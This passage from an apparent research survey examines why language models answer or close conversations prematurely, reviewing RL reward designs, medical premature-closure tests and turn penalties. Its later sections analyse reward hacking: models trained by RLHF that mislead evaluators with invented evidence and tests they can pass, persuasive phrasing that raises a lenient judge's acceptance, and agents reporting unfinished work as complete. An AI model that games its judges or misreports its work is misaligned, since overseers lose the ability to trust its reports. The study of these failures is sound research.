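Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the problem lies in the interaction, where models that are capable enough misjudge what the user intends. Early answering fits this account. "How long before Jay's ready?" is phrased as a question to be answered directly, and a model that takes it that way will give a number. A person would more likely ask what Jay still has to do.

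### Training on answers that a program can check

Models may acquire or strengthen the habit of answering too early during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common kind of training. The model tries a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a maths exercise, and receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. The reward doesn't penalise extra turns, and the model usually gives only one reply, so it has no turns to save.

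Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *ICPO*, used GRPO to train two versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on a large set of maths problems. They used split maths problems from Laban and colleagues to compare the models' replies before and after training. After this standard training, the models answered vague opening messages directly more often, and asked for clarification or expressed doubt less often.

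The reward makes this unsurprising. The training problems are complete, so asking a question is never useful and always scores 0. Even if a problem were incomplete, guessing would score better than asking. A guess that is right 2 percent of the time earns 0.02 on average, while asking earns 0 because the attempt ends before the user can reply. In the stopping rule p′ − p > c, the chance of success after a question, p′, is therefore zero, so asking is worse than guessing even when c is zero.

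GRPO magnifies the difference. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the spread of rewards in the group. Wang and colleagues used groups of eight. If one attempt is a lucky guess, six are wrong guesses and one is a sensible question, the lucky guess gets a learning signal of roughly +2.5 and each of the others gets about −0.4, so training discourages the sensible question as much as a wrong guess.

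To change this, Wang and colleagues had another model remove one or two conditions from some of the training problems, making them unsolvable. For these problems, a reply earned a reward of 1 if it asked for clarification, discussed the problem, hedged or refused, and 0 if it attempted an answer. Ordinary problems kept their usual reward. The share of replies that did not attempt an answer rose by 93 percent.

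On the split maths problems, the smaller model solved 17.0 percent before any of this training, 26.1 percent after standard training and 32.8 percent with the changed reward. The larger model's figures were 35.4, 47.2 and 55.4 percent. Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 75 percent, but that figure matches a comparison with the models before training. Compared with standard training, the changed reward improved the smaller model's result by 26 percent and the larger model's by 17 percent. The two kinds of training gave nearly equal averages on six sets of competition problems (22.9 and 23.0 for the smaller model, 37.8 and 38.2 for the larger), so the gain did not come from better mathematical ability.

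Standard training thus made the models answer vague openings more readily, but it also raised their success rate in conversation because they had become better at maths. A developer who looked only at the success rate would have seen only an improvement. The harm from answering early is visible only in the comparison with the models that had learned to wait.

It is less clear that these models learned to ask good questions. A flat refusal earned the same reward as a precise question about the missing condition. The test does not require good questions either, because the simulated user supplies another piece of the problem after any reply that does not solve it. A model could do well by writing "I can't answer that yet" until the last message. A real customer may not know that the weather affects a loose cable joint, so the assistant would have to ask about it.

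Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found a related effect with problems that have no answer. They trained four models of up to 8 billion parameters on competition maths and told them in every prompt to write "I don't know" if they didn't know. After standard training, each model did so on at most 2 percent of the unanswerable problems in the study's own test set. The training had cut refusals by more than 80 percent in some cases. When a tenth of the training problems were unanswerable and only "I don't know" earned the reward on those, three of the models refused 73 to 90 percent of the time, while the smallest hardly changed.

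### Medical questions that lack an answer or enough information

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) looked for early commitment in larger commercial models and in a field where a wrong answer can do harm. They use "premature closure" to mean any answer, advice or compliance that the available information does not safely support. This definition is broader than stopping an inquiry too soon, and their tests cover several kinds of failure.

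Their multiple-choice questions came from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exams, and AfriMed-QA, which draws on medical schools across Africa. They removed the correct option from half of the 990 questions. They told the models to reply as a careful clinician and allowed them to decline to choose. A model failed if it picked one of the remaining wrong options.

For open-ended questions, Handler and colleagues used 861 cases from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. Some lacked necessary context, some gave enough for a direct answer, and others called for a hedged one. A further 191 adversarial queries came from physicians who had written them to provoke unsafe answers. Every test ran once with an ordinary prompt and once with a safety prompt. The table gives the percentage of failures under the ordinary prompt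 and then under the safety prompt:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, right option removed | 81 → 65 | 78 → 53 | 55 → 48 | 64 → 42 | 75 → 29 |
| AfriMed-QA, right option removed | 82 → 66 | 74 → 48 | 53 → 45 | 68 → 47 | 73 → 34 |
| HealthBench | 25 → 19 | 45 → 38 | 34 → 28 | 21 → 16 | 24 → 16 |
| Adversarial queries | 59 → 51 | 91 → 82 | 77 → 62 | 74 → 54 | 90 → 76 |

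The models rank differently from test to test. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most likely to pick an invalid option and the least likely to go along with an adversarial query. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the multiple-choice questions but was second worst on HealthBench. A single tendency to commit too early would have produced a more consistent ranking, so developers should not expect one test of premature closure to substitute for another.

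The adversarial queries in particular seem to measure whether a model gives in to an instruction, rather than whether it answers too early. In one, a five-year-old has had three days of pain in the lower right abdomen, with fever and several classic signs of appendicitis. The user tells the model to write notes sending the child home with oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied under both prompts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. The models hardly needed to ask more questions, because the case already contained enough information to reject the plan.

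The HealthBench results are closer to everyday use. Under the ordinary prompt, the failure rate for vague questions with no sign of danger averaged 81 percent, ranging from 73 percent for GPT-5.4 to 96 percent for DeepSeek R1. For vague questions that might be urgent, it averaged 19 percent, ranging from 5 to 36 percent. Handler and colleagues suggest that models have learned to react to signs of danger, which training material may stress, and are much worse at detecting missing information when nothing looks alarming.

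That is plausible, but the two rates count different things. In the low-risk cases, a reply failed if it answered directly without seeking clarification. In the urgent cases, it failed if it gave advice without directing the patient to appropriate care. A model that sends everyone with chest pain to an emergency department would pass the urgent cases without asking anything. The difference between the rates therefore shows that models recognise many emergencies, but not that they gather more information in them.

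Answering a low-risk question directly is not always a mistake, since guessing first can be better when errors are harmless and easy to correct. The physicians behind HealthBench judged that these cases needed more context, which is a good reason to ask, but they did not weigh the value of a question against the trouble of another turn. The 81 percent is best read as the share of replies that did not ask a question, and some of those questions may not have been worth asking.

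The set-up may also have raised the rates. The ordinary prompt for open-ended questions asked for "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response", which does little to encourage asking a question. GPT-5.4 judged the main results, but it was also one of the models tested and had the lowest failure rate on HealthBench. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with it fairly well.

### What the safety prompt changed

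For multiple-choice questions, the safety prompt told the model to abstain unless it was highly confident that one option was clearly correct. Average failures fell from about 70 to 48 percent on both question sets. Grok 3 improved the most, by 46 points on MedQA, but became less accurate on the questions that still had a correct option. The other four models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy.

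The open-ended version told the model to recommend immediate care in a possible emergency and to express uncertainty when it lacked the information for safe, specific advice. It lowered failures by 4 to 8 points on HealthBench and by 9 to 20 on the adversarial queries, where every model still failed more than half the time. When questions gave sufficient context, the models asked for clarification or referred the patient onward in about 3.5 percent of cases under either prompt, so the added caution did not lead to needless questions.

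A prompt like this can make an assistant more cautious without making it ask questions. One patient described recurring hand tremors with no further context. Grok 3 first gave a long list of possible causes with interim advice. With the safety prompt, it mentioned causes briefly, recommended seeing a healthcare provider and explained when to seek emergency care. Its score on the physicians' criteria rose from 0.08 to 0.75. The second reply is safer, but the improvement came from referring the patient to a provider. An internet provider's assistant that referred every vague fault to a technician would be similarly safe but not very useful.

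When Laban and colleagues told the assistant in the split conversations that the user would probably reveal the task over several turns, performance rose by only about 1 percent.

### Which causes the evidence supports, and why turn costs are not among them

The best-supported cause of early answering is that training gives no credit for abstaining or asking. Shi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues each trained the same models with and without such credit, and the models' behaviour changed accordingly. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025), which also rewards abstention, reports gains in code, database and tool tasks as well as maths. The controlled comparisons used small models and mostly maths tasks, so it is uncertain how much of the early answering in GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.7 has the same cause.

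Rewarding replies one at a time probably also contributes to early answers, since a question's benefit comes later, as Wu and colleagues argued. But *ICPO* also trains on single replies, and it gets models to answer early less often by rewarding a question before it's clear whether asking it helps. Training on whole conversations is therefore not the only way to reduce early answers, although it may be needed to teach a model which questions are useful.

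The evidence for poor calibration, a mismatch between a model's confidence and how often it is right, is more indirect. If a model had no usable signal of its own uncertainty, telling it to abstain when unsure would remove about as many right answers as wrong ones. Excluding Grok 3, the safety prompt lowered invalid choices by about 18 points and accuracy by only one point. These models therefore had some signal of their uncertainty but did not act on it by default. Even with an explicit instruction to abstain, they still picked an invalid option about half the time, which suggests that they were often confident and wrong. A direct test would compare their stated confidence with their accuracy, question by question.

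None of these studies can show the effect of penalising each turn, because none of them varied such a penalty. Wang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues changed which replies earned a reward, but neither group penalised turns. Handler and colleagues changed only the prompt and judged single replies. The test by Laban and colleagues gives the assistant several attempts and counts the best, so it slightly favours long conversations. It also examines finished models, and most of their makers have not published the full rewards used in training. Some of those rewards may have favoured short conversations. The small training experiments are therefore the strongest evidence that early answering can arise without any reward for speed.

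Measuring the effect of a per-turn penalty requires at least two copies of one model, trained identically except for the penalty. In four of the six tasks that Laban and colleagues used, models already attempted an answer in the first turn most of the time, so even a harmful penalty could hardly make them answer sooner. A difference would be more likely to appear in code and maths, where the timing of the first attempt varied.

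## What happens when training charges for each turn?

*Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) comes close to making this comparison. It trains models to solve reasoning problems over several turns with different rewards. One reward falls as the number of turns rises, while another depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Accuracy on test problems was similar under both. The main difference was that multi-turn training with the speed reward made models better at solving problems in a single attempt. This makes sense because a correct first answer avoids further turns.

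This is evidence against the idea that any penalty for turns must make answers worse. It is weaker evidence about premature closure, because a model got no reward for a wrong answer, and accuracy alone can't show whether it asked fewer questions.

### Rewarding earlier success

*A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) also rewards solving problems in fewer turns. Models trained on single attempts often repeat themselves when a user rejects their answer. In this paper, the model is told only "Let's try again" after each wrong answer during training and can then make another attempt. This training raised accuracy over several turns by up to 14 percent without reducing performance on single attempts. *Let's Try Again*, the workshop version, reports that the gains carried over to science and general-knowledge questions.

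The reward favours few turns when the model succeeds and varied attempts when it fails. It is meant to produce careful answers in each turn, which is compatible with penalising turns because the model can reason at length within a turn without a larger penalty. The 14 percent is the effect of the whole method, including the chance to retry, so it doesn't measure the effect of the speed reward alone. With this method, a wrong answer leads straight to another attempt, whereas the customer with the loose cable joint can't ask for one until the connection drops in the evening.

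Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, isolated a reward for speed more cleanly. They built eight simulated settings, including travel booking, retail service and guessing games, in which an assistant earns rewards as it makes progress. They trained open Qwen3 models on five of the settings and tested them on all eight. GRPO needs one score for each conversation, and Qian and colleagues compared two ways of computing it from the rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on:

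plain sum: r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

discounted sum: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ = 0.8.

Under the discounted sum, a reward in the fourth turn counts about half as much as one in the first. There was no separate penalty per turn.

In the basic comparison, every turn of a conversation received equal credit. Qian and colleagues also tried crediting turns individually. When each turn got only its own reward, training collapsed, because a useful question usually earns no reward in the turn when the assistant asks it. A better variant gave each turn the discounted total of its own and all later rewards, so a question also received credit for the success it led to. The table lists this variant as "discounted, with credit by turn".

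| Model and scoring | Average score | Turn of last reward | Score weighted toward early rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, plain sum | 0.508 | 6.2 | 0.453 |
| 8B, discounted | 0.565 | 6.6 | 0.652 |
| 8B, discounted, with credit by turn | 0.554 | 5.1 | 0.651 |
| 4B, plain sum | 0.466 | 5.4 | 0.512 |
| 4B, discounted | 0.527 | 6.1 | 0.642 |
| 4B, discounted, with credit by turn | 0.490 | 5.7 | 0.621 |

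(8B and 4B are the models' sizes, 8 and 4 billion parameters.)

The discount improved the average score by 11 percent in the larger model and 13 percent in the smaller one. The assistants earned more of their reward early but also kept earning it until slightly later in the conversation, so they had evidently not learned to give up. With credit by turn, the larger model earned its last reward about a turn sooner than under the plain sum and still scored higher. Conversations can continue after the last reward, so these figures don't show whether users went through fewer turns overall.

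The discount also didn't make the assistants worse at asking questions. In one setting kept out of training, the assistant has to ask questions to find out what a vague request leaves out. The discount raised the score there from 1.63 to 1.82 for the larger model and from 1.72 to 1.81 for the smaller. This is the best evidence among these experiments that an assistant can be rewarded for speed and still ask useful questions, or even better ones.

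Two features of the set-up probably helped. First, a discount alone never makes giving up the best choice when failure scores zero, as the stopping rule showed. Second, in most of these settings a fixed rule ended the conversation when the task was complete or the turns ran out, so the assistant could not earn a reward by ending the conversation itself.

Results were mixed in the setting most like customer support, which has 165 retail and airline tasks and gives credit only for completed tasks. The larger model completed 35 with the plain sum, 30 with the discount and 23 with the discount and credit by turn. The smaller model completed 22, 33 and 22, respectively. Differences of this size can arise by chance, and their direction differs between the two models, so they neither confirm the general improvement nor show harm.

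### Charging for length

Wu and colleagues penalize tokens instead of turns and cap the penalty at 1. For maths and code they set the weight λ to 0.0005 per token, so the penalty for a 200-token exchange is 0.1, a tenth of the reward for a correct maths answer. For documents, whose length varies more, they set λ to 0.0001, so the penalty for the same exchange is 0.02.

Because the penalty has a maximum, it discourages length mainly in the earlier part of a long conversation. In the maths setting, the penalty reaches its maximum of 1 after 2,000 tokens, and further tokens don't increase it. In the tests, even the version of the model that wrote the least produced about 2,370 tokens per maths conversation, not counting the user's messages. In a document task, the penalty keeps growing until 10,000 tokens.

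Training with this per-turn penalty made the model ask more questions. Wu and colleagues took a version trained only on coding tasks and tested it on questions about short texts, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16 percent for the model it started from. It also asked more often when it had no need to, answering 72 percent of the clear questions directly, down from 90 percent.

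The engagement rating in the reward explains why. The judge's instructions reserve the highest rating for an assistant that asks all the relevant questions, and that rating could outweigh the length penalty. The result shows that a length penalty need not suppress questions, but Wu and colleagues did not report a run that removed only the penalty, so its separate effect is unclear.

In one of their examples, asking questions first makes the conversation shorter. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model assumes the user also wants lower-case text and no common words such as "the". The simulated user corrects it, but the final program still fails. The trained model starts with questions about how to split the text, how to handle errors and whether the necessary software is installed. Its program passes every test, with less text in total. Across the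 coding tasks, the version that performed best on length used 18 percent fewer tokens than the original model, and the share of tests passed rose from 9.3 to 13.0 percent. For documents, length fell by 20 percent and similarity to the target article rose from 32.2 to 36.8 on a 100-point scale.

The study with 201 people supports the same conclusion, but participants had to complete at least eight turns, so the assistant cannot have saved them time by ending the conversation after two or three. The savings must have come from quicker turns or from less work after the eighth. This is good evidence that training can remove waste, but little evidence about whether an assistant would close too early without that minimum. Some participants also complained that the trained assistant asked for information they had already given it.

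### How GRPO can magnify a small charge

Under GRPO, even a tiny per-turn penalty meant only as a tie-breaker can supply the whole training signal when a group's rewards are otherwise equal. GRPO in its usual form divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which in this case is also tiny, so the division magnifies the penalty's effect.

Suppose four attempts all succeed, in 2, 4, 6 and 8 turns, and each earns a reward of 1 minus a penalty of c per turn. The rewards are 1 − 2c, 1 − 4c, 1 − 6c and 1 − 8c. Their average is 1 − 5c, so they differ from it by +3c, +c, −c and −3c. Their standard deviation is √5c, or about 2.24c. Dividing the differences by the standard deviation cancels c and gives scores of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so a penalty of 0.001 per turn produces the same scores as a penalty of 0.1.

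This changes when some attempts fail. If the two-turn attempt fails and the other three succeed, the difference between success and failure accounts for nearly all the spread, and a small turn penalty hardly matters. The table shows both cases for a turn penalty of 0.01, with and without the division.

| Attempt | All succeed, divided | All succeed, undivided | Two-turn attempt fails, divided | Two-turn attempt fails, undivided |
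|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 turns | +1.34 | +0.03 | −1.73 | −0.72 |
| 4 turns | +0.45 | +0.01 | +0.63 | +0.26 |
| 6 turns | −0.45 | −0.01 | +0.58 | +0.24 |
| 8 turns | −1.34 | −0.03 | +0.53 | +0.22 |

If the judge mistakenly marks the two-turn failure as a success, that attempt's score rises from −1.73 to +1.34. The score of the eight-turn attempt, which did solve the problem, falls from +0.53 to −1.34. Training would then favour a quick false closure over a slow solution, even though the penalty for each turn was only a hundredth of the reward for a success.

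When every attempt in a group fails, the scores are the same as when every attempt succeeds, because the attempts again differ only in their turn penalty. The quickest failure gets +1.34. Discounting the reward avoids this, because a failure's reward of zero stays zero, but it doesn't stop small differences between successes from being magnified. With a discount factor of 0.99, the four successful attempts would score almost exactly as they do with a turn penalty.

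The effect is strongest on tasks that the model always solves or never solves, or that a lenient judge always passes. It can also grow during training. As a model improves, more of its groups consist entirely of successes, and speed becomes the only thing left to learn from them. If the successes are real, this may be harmless or useful. Qian and colleagues divided by the spread and discounted later rewards, and their models improved. (They also added a small constant to the spread before dividing, which limits the magnification of extremely small differences.)

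The simplest remedy is to leave out the division. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* when they trained a customer-support agent, following an earlier variant of the method called Dr. GRPO. They did so to keep a task from gaining weight merely because its attempts earned similar rewards. In the example, the scores among four successes shrink to between −0.03 and +0.03, while a failure still scores −0.72. The penalty for each turn then has roughly the influence its designer chose. But the order of the attempts stays the same, so the shortest apparent success still scores highest.

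Other training methods can also discard the size of a reward difference. Wu and colleagues trained some versions of their model on pairs of replies, one marked as better and one as worse. Each pair records which reply had the higher reward, but not by how much. If two replies lead to equally good results, a difference of a few tokens can determine which one the model learns to prefer.

### Shorter answers without any charge

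GRPO can shorten a model's reasoning even when the reward doesn't depend on length. *Done Is Better than Perfect* (2025) divides a model's written reasoning into rounds so that the model can produce a candidate answer as soon as possible. The paper calls these rounds turns, though no user takes part. Its reward has no term for the number of rounds, because GRPO itself already favors shorter reasoning that reaches a correct answer. The number of rounds fell substantially in training.

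Averaging is a likely source of this bias. Many versions of GRPO divide an attempt's learning signal by its length. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, divides by the number of turns. Each turn in a conversation that scores +1 then gets a learning signal of 0.5 if the conversation has two turns, but only 0.125 if it has eight. Long failures also get a weaker correction per turn, so the formula favours brevity only among successes. Training without a penalty for each turn may therefore still favour short conversations, and a fair test of the penalty needs the same training formula in the runs with and without it.

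An agent can stop searching even when training does not penalise searches. Stoianov and colleagues trained a support agent to answer questions about a company's referral programme, in which customers earn bonuses for inviting friends. Before replying, the agent can look up the customer's records and search a knowledge base of product rules. Early versions nearly stopped using the knowledge base. They answered from memorised patterns instead and made more unsupported statements.

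The reward in those runs was

2pc / (p + c),

where p is a score for how well the evidence supports the reply's factual claims, and c (here not a cost) is a score for how much of a human operator's verified answer the reply covers. Nothing in the formula charges for turns, tokens or searches. The charge for length came only with the final version of the reward. An explicit efficiency term was therefore not the cause.

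It is less clear why the agent stopped searching, because Stoianov and colleagues did not test the possible explanations separately. Their description suggests that memorised answers earned enough reward to make searching unnecessary. The hidden preference for short successes may also have contributed, but magnification from dividing by the group's spread probably did not, because their training setup leaves out that step. If an agent stops searching after a developer adds a turn cost, the developer cannot assume that the turn cost is the cause.

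Stoianov and colleagues responded by adding 0.2pq to the reward, where q is the share of the relevant knowledge-base sections that the agent had retrieved. The agent then retrieved more of those sections, and the share of its answers with unsupported or otherwise faulty statements fell from 32.5 to 26.7 percent. But it answered fewer requests, and the share of its responses that addressed the customer's need fell from 68 to 60 percent. Doubling the bonus raised the share of faulty answers to 30.7 percent, possibly because the total reward cannot exceed 1 and a larger bonus let the agent reach that limit with a worse answer.

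The same training also gave the agent little reason to ask questions. It scored only the agent's response to the customer's latest message, so a question earned no credit for the information it drew out in the customer's reply. A message with no factual claims, such as a clarifying question, could receive at most 0.6 for precision. The finished agent gave a direct answer in 89 percent of test cases. GPT-5.5, a larger commercial model, did so in 72 percent and more often asked a question, handed the customer over to a person or left the topic. GPT-5.5 addressed the customer's need in 86 percent of cases, compared with 71.5 percent for the trained agent, but made about twice as many faulty statements. Training had made the agent more accurate about the facts, but its readiness to answer made its responses less relevant.

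### When shorter reasoning removes checking

Before they reply, many models write out their reasoning, and a charge for tokens covers this text too. Some of it is repetition, and some is checking that prevents mistakes. Stoianov and colleagues measured the difference by limiting the finished agent's reasoning when it was in use, without retraining it:

| Limit on reasoning | Faulty answers | Responses that addressed the need | Length of the longest 1 percent |
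|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 15.3% | 58.3% | over 1,081 tokens |
| 1,000 tokens | 12.7% | 74.1% | over 1,521 tokens |
| 3,000 tokens | 10.3% | 73.1% | over 1,931 tokens |
| 5,000 tokens | 8.6% | 71.5% | over 1,937 tokens |
| No limit | 8.4% | 73.5% | over 2,684 tokens |

Removing the 5,000-token limit barely changed the rate of faulty answers, so the agent did not need the extra reasoning. Cutting the limit to 1,000 tokens raised the rate by about half. The difference in the rate between the 3,000-token and 5,000-token limits may be due to chance, because 99 percent of conversations used fewer than 2,000 tokens under either limit.

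A measure of helpfulness would not have revealed the damage, because the agent addressed the customer's need slightly more often with a limit of 1,000 tokens than with 5,000. But with the lower limit, its answers more often contained statements that the evidence didn't support or that broke the company's rules. A judge that scores only whether a reply looks relevant would prefer the agent with the lower limit.

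Stoianov and colleagues also tested a checking step, in which GPT-5.5 drafted a reply, looked for unsupported claims and broken rules, and then wrote the final version. This lowered the rate of faulty answers only slightly, from 17.5 to 15.8 percent, and the share of responses that addressed the user's need fell from 86 to 83 percent.

These were limits and instructions at the time of use. For a charge during training, the closest comparison is between the last two versions of the same agent's reward. The final version added penalties for badly formed output and for excessive length. The main length penalty multiplied the reward by

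min(1, (5000/N)²),

where N is the number of tokens the agent generated in the whole attempt. Up to 5,000 tokens the factor is 1 and length costs nothing. At 6,000 tokens it is about 0.69, and at 10,000 it is 0.25. Separate penalties halved the reward if a single step of the agent ran past 5,000 tokens or if the output was malformed.

With the penalties, the rate of faulty answers rose from 8.1 to 8.6 percent, the share of responses that addressed the need rose from 70.5 to 71.5 percent, and the share of direct answers fell from 89.3 to 88.9 percent. None of these changes is large enough to matter. Stoianov and colleagues had set the threshold so that only the longest 1 percent of GPT-5.5's attempts would exceed it, so the penalty discouraged little ordinary work and left normal checking alone. The same result may not hold for a penalty that applies from the first turn.

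The 2025 and 2026 experiments therefore support a narrow conclusion about written reasoning. Training and limits can remove much of the text with little loss in performance when the text is at the long end of what the task needs. Performance drops when the limit cuts into the text where the model compares its answer with the evidence, and the drop appears first in measures of correctness.

### Whether customers came back

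Stoianov and colleagues also compared their agent with the company's older rule-based bot in live service. An eight-day randomised test assigned about 17,500 conversations to each. The new agent closed 80.8 percent without a human operator, compared with 63.3 percent for the old bot. Many of those closures could still be false because, as they note, a closed conversation is not necessarily solved.

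They therefore tracked repeat contact within 48 hours, which fell from 34.1 to 28.9 percent. Experts reviewed samples of the conversations and found errors in 9.3 percent of the new agent's and 25.9 percent of the old bot's. Closure rose while repeat contact and errors fell, which is strong evidence that the extra closures were not mostly false. The repeat-contact measure would miss customers who gave up or returned after two days.

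The test compared two entire systems with different models, tools and knowledge bases, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the length penalty. The reward also had no per-turn penalty. Still, an experiment on per-turn penalties would need to measure an outcome like repeat contact, and neither Wu and colleagues nor Qian and colleagues report anything similar. These experiments and the comparison of speed and correctness rewards on reasoning problems all leave out the most direct test. That test would change only the per-turn penalty and count questions asked, correct solutions and false closures.

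### Limits on questions and budgets for costs

A cap on the number of turns is cruder than a per-turn penalty, but it makes the value of extra turns easier to see. In *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to question users before a separate research agent starts work. The research may take half an hour, so a misunderstood request wastes far more time than a question takes. They let the assistant ask questions for 3 to 12 turns and checked those questions against a list of things the simulated user wanted but had not mentioned.

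The questions uncovered 14 percent of these hidden wishes with 3 turns and 27 percent with 9. The final research reports also matched the users' needs better with 9 turns, although the share of questions that hit a hidden wish fell from 43 to 36 percent. With 12 turns, the assistant uncovered only slightly more, and the reports got worse. Luo and colleagues attribute this to diminishing returns and to the noise that long dialogues add.

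A limit of 3 turns would therefore have saved the user six exchanges but produced a worse report than 9 turns did, and a limit of 12 would have wasted their time and also produced a worse report. The best number is specific to this task. Nine questions may be reasonable before a half-hour investigation, but probably not for a dropped internet connection. The experiment also doesn't test when an assistant chooses to stop, because each dialogue ran for a set number of turns.

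IntentRL's reward has no charge per turn. If a question raises no objection, it earns

2 × relevance + format,

where relevance measures how closely the question matches something the user has yet to reveal. Format is 1 for a single question, 0.5 for two in one message and 0 for more. That discourages an assistant from stacking questions to save turns. Questions that repeat earlier ones or wander off the subject lose points instead. When Luo and colleagues removed these penalties, the share of hidden wishes that the assistant uncovered fell from 27 to 16 percent. Charging for bad questions had made room for good ones, which a flat charge on every turn cannot do.

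Gao and colleagues put a price on a different resource. Their agent handles complaints for a food-delivery service and can offer vouchers as compensation. They describe a settlement that takes an unnecessary voucher or an overlong dialogue as a "false success", but their formula charges only for vouchers. The learning signal for each turn starts from

satisfaction + conduct − λ × voucher.

Satisfaction is the simulated customer's final rating, conduct is a score for how well the turn follows the rules of good service, and voucher is 1 if the agent offers compensation in that turn and 0 otherwise. During training, a controller raises λ when the agent gives vouchers in more than the target of 30 percent of conversations and lowers it when the agent gives them in fewer.

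Gao and colleagues compared the adjustable penalty with a fixed penalty and with no penalty, using a 7-billion-parameter model. Without a penalty, the agent gave vouchers in 38.8 percent of conversations, and customers rated it 2.60 out of 5. A fixed penalty cut vouchers to 24.6 percent, well below the target, and satisfaction fell to 2.52. With the adjustable penalty, vouchers were at 30.8 percent and satisfaction rose to 2.74.

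The differences in satisfaction are small, and the best version's rating varied by about 0.1 between test runs, so the ranking of the three versions is uncertain. The effect on vouchers is clearer. A fixed penalty made the agent too sparing with them, though customers sometimes needed them, and a fixed penalty per turn could likewise make an assistant ask too few questions. An adjustable penalty would let a designer set a target for the average number of turns instead of guessing how much to penalize each one. But it would control only the average, so an assistant could meet the target by closing difficult cases early and using the saved turns on easy ones.

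## Can an assistant earn reward for a problem it has not solved?

The stopping rule p′ − p > c takes for granted that only a real solution earns the reward. In training, the reward goes to whatever the judge accepts. Let q be the chance that the judge accepts a wrong answer, and suppose for simplicity that it always accepts a right one. Answering at once then earns p + (1 − p)q on average, since the assistant collects the reward whenever it is right and also in a fraction q of the cases where it is wrong. Asking one question first earns p′ + (1 − p′)q − c. The gain from asking is therefore

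(p′ − p)(1 − q) − c.

With the familiar values p = 0.8, p′ = 0.95 and c = 0.1, the best choice depends on the judge:

| Chance that the judge accepts a wrong answer (q) | Answer now | Ask first | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| 1/3 | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.875 | −0.025 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

In every row, the true success rate is 80 percent without the question and 95 percent with it. At q = 0.5, training favours the assistant that doesn't ask the question, even though it is wrong four times as often.

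The condition for asking can also take the form p′ − p > c/(1 − q), so a lenient judge has the same effect as a higher turn cost. A q of 0.5 doubles the cost and a q of 0.8 multiplies it by five. If turns are free, a question that helps still pays at any q below 1, though by less. The combination is what does the damage: a turn cost that is harmless with a reliable judge can suppress useful questions with a lenient one. (If the judge also rejects right answers with chance r, the factor 1 − q becomes 1 − q − r, which weakens the case for asking further.)

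In the router conversation, a judge that reads only the transcript will accept the software update even if the real cause is a loose cable joint. For that fault, q is 1, and asking about the weather earns −c.

### What persuading the judge is worth

An assistant's wording can also change q. Suppose a reassuring sentence raises it by an amount Δ. Persuasion makes a difference only when the answer is wrong, so the sentence is worth

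(1 − p)Δ.

If Δ is 0.2, the sentence adds 0.01 to the expected reward on an easy problem that the assistant solves 95 percent of the time, and 0.14 on a hard problem that it solves 30 percent of the time. Steering therefore raises the expected reward most on the problems the assistant is least likely to have solved.

On the hard problem, the reassuring sentence can also earn more reward than asking a question. Suppose that q is 0.5, that each turn reduces the reward by 0.1, and that a good question would raise the chance of success from 30 to 50 percent. Asking the question would change the expected reward by 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.1, which is zero. The reassuring sentence raises q to 0.7, which adds 0.14 to the expected reward without using an extra turn. With q at 0.7, asking the question would lower the expected reward by 0.04, so persuasion also reduces the incentive to ask.

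If confident endings score well, training will produce more of them, even if the assistant has no plan to deceive. The incentive is clearest after a failed attempt, when claiming success earns q on average and admitting the failure earns nothing.

### Convincing people who have little time

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made the first good measurements of a rising q in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard training on people's ratings.) They trained small models of about 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They gave people three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes for each program, and paid them more for correct judgments.

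Training made the evaluators approve more outputs but hardly made the outputs more correct. For answers about passages, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved rose from 41 to 65 percent with one reward and from 47 to 70 percent with another. For programs, it rose from 30 to 48 percent. These rates directly estimate q. The models gave single replies and had no turn penalty, but in the stopping rule a rise in q from 0.41 to 0.65 would raise the effective penalty per turn from 1.7 to 2.9 times its nominal value.

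In a pilot study, evaluators usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, the model's wrong programs could pass every test that evaluators wrote, whereas the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their tests. On the reading task, the model learned to support wrong answers with invented evidence, including statistics, that people found convincing.

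The evaluators kept up their effort, using the full three minutes on answers from both models and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Hurried ratings in training can't fully explain the result either, because one of the reading rewards came from people who had worked without a time limit. In a further comparison, models trained on true correctness improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the problem came from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

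### Agents that report unfinished work as finished

Those models had to make a wrong answer look right, but the agents of 2026 often do long tasks that nobody watches, and the user may see little more than a closing report. *MCAIR* (2026) defines "completion unfaithfulness" by comparing two yes-or-no judgments: whether the record of the agent's actions supports the conclusion that it completed the task, and whether its report claims or strongly implies that it did. An agent that fails and reports the failure is faithful by this definition.

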